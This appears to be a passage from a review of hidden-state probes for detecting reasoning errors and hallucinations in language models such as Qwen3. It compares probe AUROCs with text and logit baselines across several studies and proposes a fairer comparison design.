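Probes can also give a false impression of how a model's reasoning went wrong. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied incorrect solutions to hard mathematics problems by Qwen3 4B and 8B. They cut each solution off at many points, let the model continue several times from each, and recorded how often it reached the right answer. If $V_t$ is the success rate from step $t$, the best chance still ahead is

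$$V_t^* = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'}$$

An attempt counted as beyond recovery once this value was 0.1 or lower. Some attempts were beyond recovery from the start, some became so at a particular step, and some could still have succeeded at every point checked.

The researchers trained a probe to predict whether the final answer was right. It reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both models, while a classifier using only text features reached 0.78 and 0.77. The difference was smaller than the 0.05 they had required in advance as evidence that the hidden states contributed something. They counted an incorrect solution as missed if the probe gave it at least a 50% chance of being right.

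| Type of incorrect solution | Missed, Qwen3 4B | Missed, Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond recovery from the start | 72% | 80% |
| Lost at one step | 71% | 81% |
| Still recoverable | 49% | 47% |

The probe was therefore worst at detecting failures that the model could not fix by continuing. One possible reason is that after accepting a mistake, a model may reason smoothly from it, so its hidden states resemble those of a correct solution.

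Subhnil and colleagues trained a second probe on the same hidden states, using the success rates of the continuations as labels, and it usually ranked the two kinds of failure the other way. For Qwen3 8B, the original probe rated a solution lost at one step as more likely to be right than a recoverable one 76% of the time, compared with 40% for the second probe. The two probes also differed in design, so the labels may not explain the whole reversal. Either way, a probe's ranking of two kinds of failure can't be taken as the model's own assessment of them.

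Finding the step at which a solution was lost was harder still. These steps tend to come late, so the researchers compared the probes with a simple rule that uses only the solution's length and always guesses the same fraction of the way through. For Qwen3 4B, the rule came within two steps of the correct step in 46.9% of cases, and a probe trained for the task did so in 46.3%. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten runs, although an average of several probes did slightly better in one setting. Flaws in the data may have lowered the probes' accuracy, since the labels came from only a few continuations per step and, for about half of the solutions, the hidden state recorded for the final step came from an earlier one.

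A probe that scores well on one task may score poorly on another. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports a probe that detected errors in Qwen2.5-3B's mathematical reasoning with an AUROC of 0.955 on 100 examples. On a set of science questions, probes trained on mathematics scored only 0.54–0.55, while probes trained on those questions scored 0.63–0.69.

### What a fair comparison would need

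The table shows how far the hidden-state probe scored above or below what it was compared with. Differences are in AUROC unless the table gives another measure.

| Study | What the detector predicts | Comparison | Was the comparison trained? | Probe's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | A planted error in the prompt | Best of six logit statistics | No | +0.30 to +0.41 |
| Mishra and colleagues | Sensitivity to an irrelevant detail | Entropy | Yes | +0.03 |
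| Roy and colleagues | Wrong trivia answers | Probability of the answer | No | −0.10 to +0.03 |
| Li and colleagues | Invented identifiers | Text, probability statistics and repeated answers | Yes | −0.06 to −0.05 |
| Li and colleagues | Wrong multiple-choice answers | Text, probability statistics and repeated answers | Yes | +0.01 to +0.05 |
| Beigelman and Freiman | Wrong image labels | Highest logits | Yes | −0.15 to −0.07 (precision–recall area) |
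| Subhnil and colleagues | Wrong mathematics answers | Text features, no logits | Yes | +0.04 |

The only very large advantage for probes comes from a study that compared the probe with an untrained baseline, on a target that was partly visible in the prompt. Roy and colleagues also used an untrained baseline, but theirs usually beat the probe, so training alone doesn't explain why the results differ between studies.

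A fair test would train the same kind of classifier on each of three inputs from the same token position: the log-probabilities of the full vocabulary, the last hidden state, and the hidden state of a middle layer. All three classifiers would need the same examples and amount of tuning, and the researchers would need to choose the middle layer without looking at the test data.

Linear classifiers should score almost the same on the log-probabilities as on the last hidden state, apart from the rounding and fitting problems described earlier. Comparing these scores with those from the middle layer is more informative. If the middle layer scored much higher, it would contain information that a linear classifier could no longer find by the time the model computed its logits. The test should also include nonlinear classifiers and sorted logits, since a linear classifier on unsorted logits can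 miss when the top logits are nearly equal.

To support conclusions about conflict, the test would need examples with a known conflict, such as passages that contradict the model's memory. Adding matched passages that agree with that memory, and a classifier that reads only the text, would show whether the detectors had just learned to recognise the wording.

None of these studies ran that test. Fedzechkina and colleagues came closest in the Apple study of image questions, where they trained linear probes on both logits and hidden states. In the version dated October 2026, adding more logits kept improving the results, without the decline described earlier. With 15 times as many logits as layers, the probe for Qwen3-VL-8B identified the material of the object in the question with 82% accuracy and its size with 87%, compared with 84% and 89% from the best hidden state. The number of background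 objects was harder to recover, and the average error was 0.84 from the logits and 0.60 from the hidden state. But the study used neither the full vocabulary nor examples of conflict.

Many existing probing studies could partly answer this question without new experiments, because the difference in probe performance between a study's best layer and its last layer roughly estimates what a linear probe on the logits would miss.
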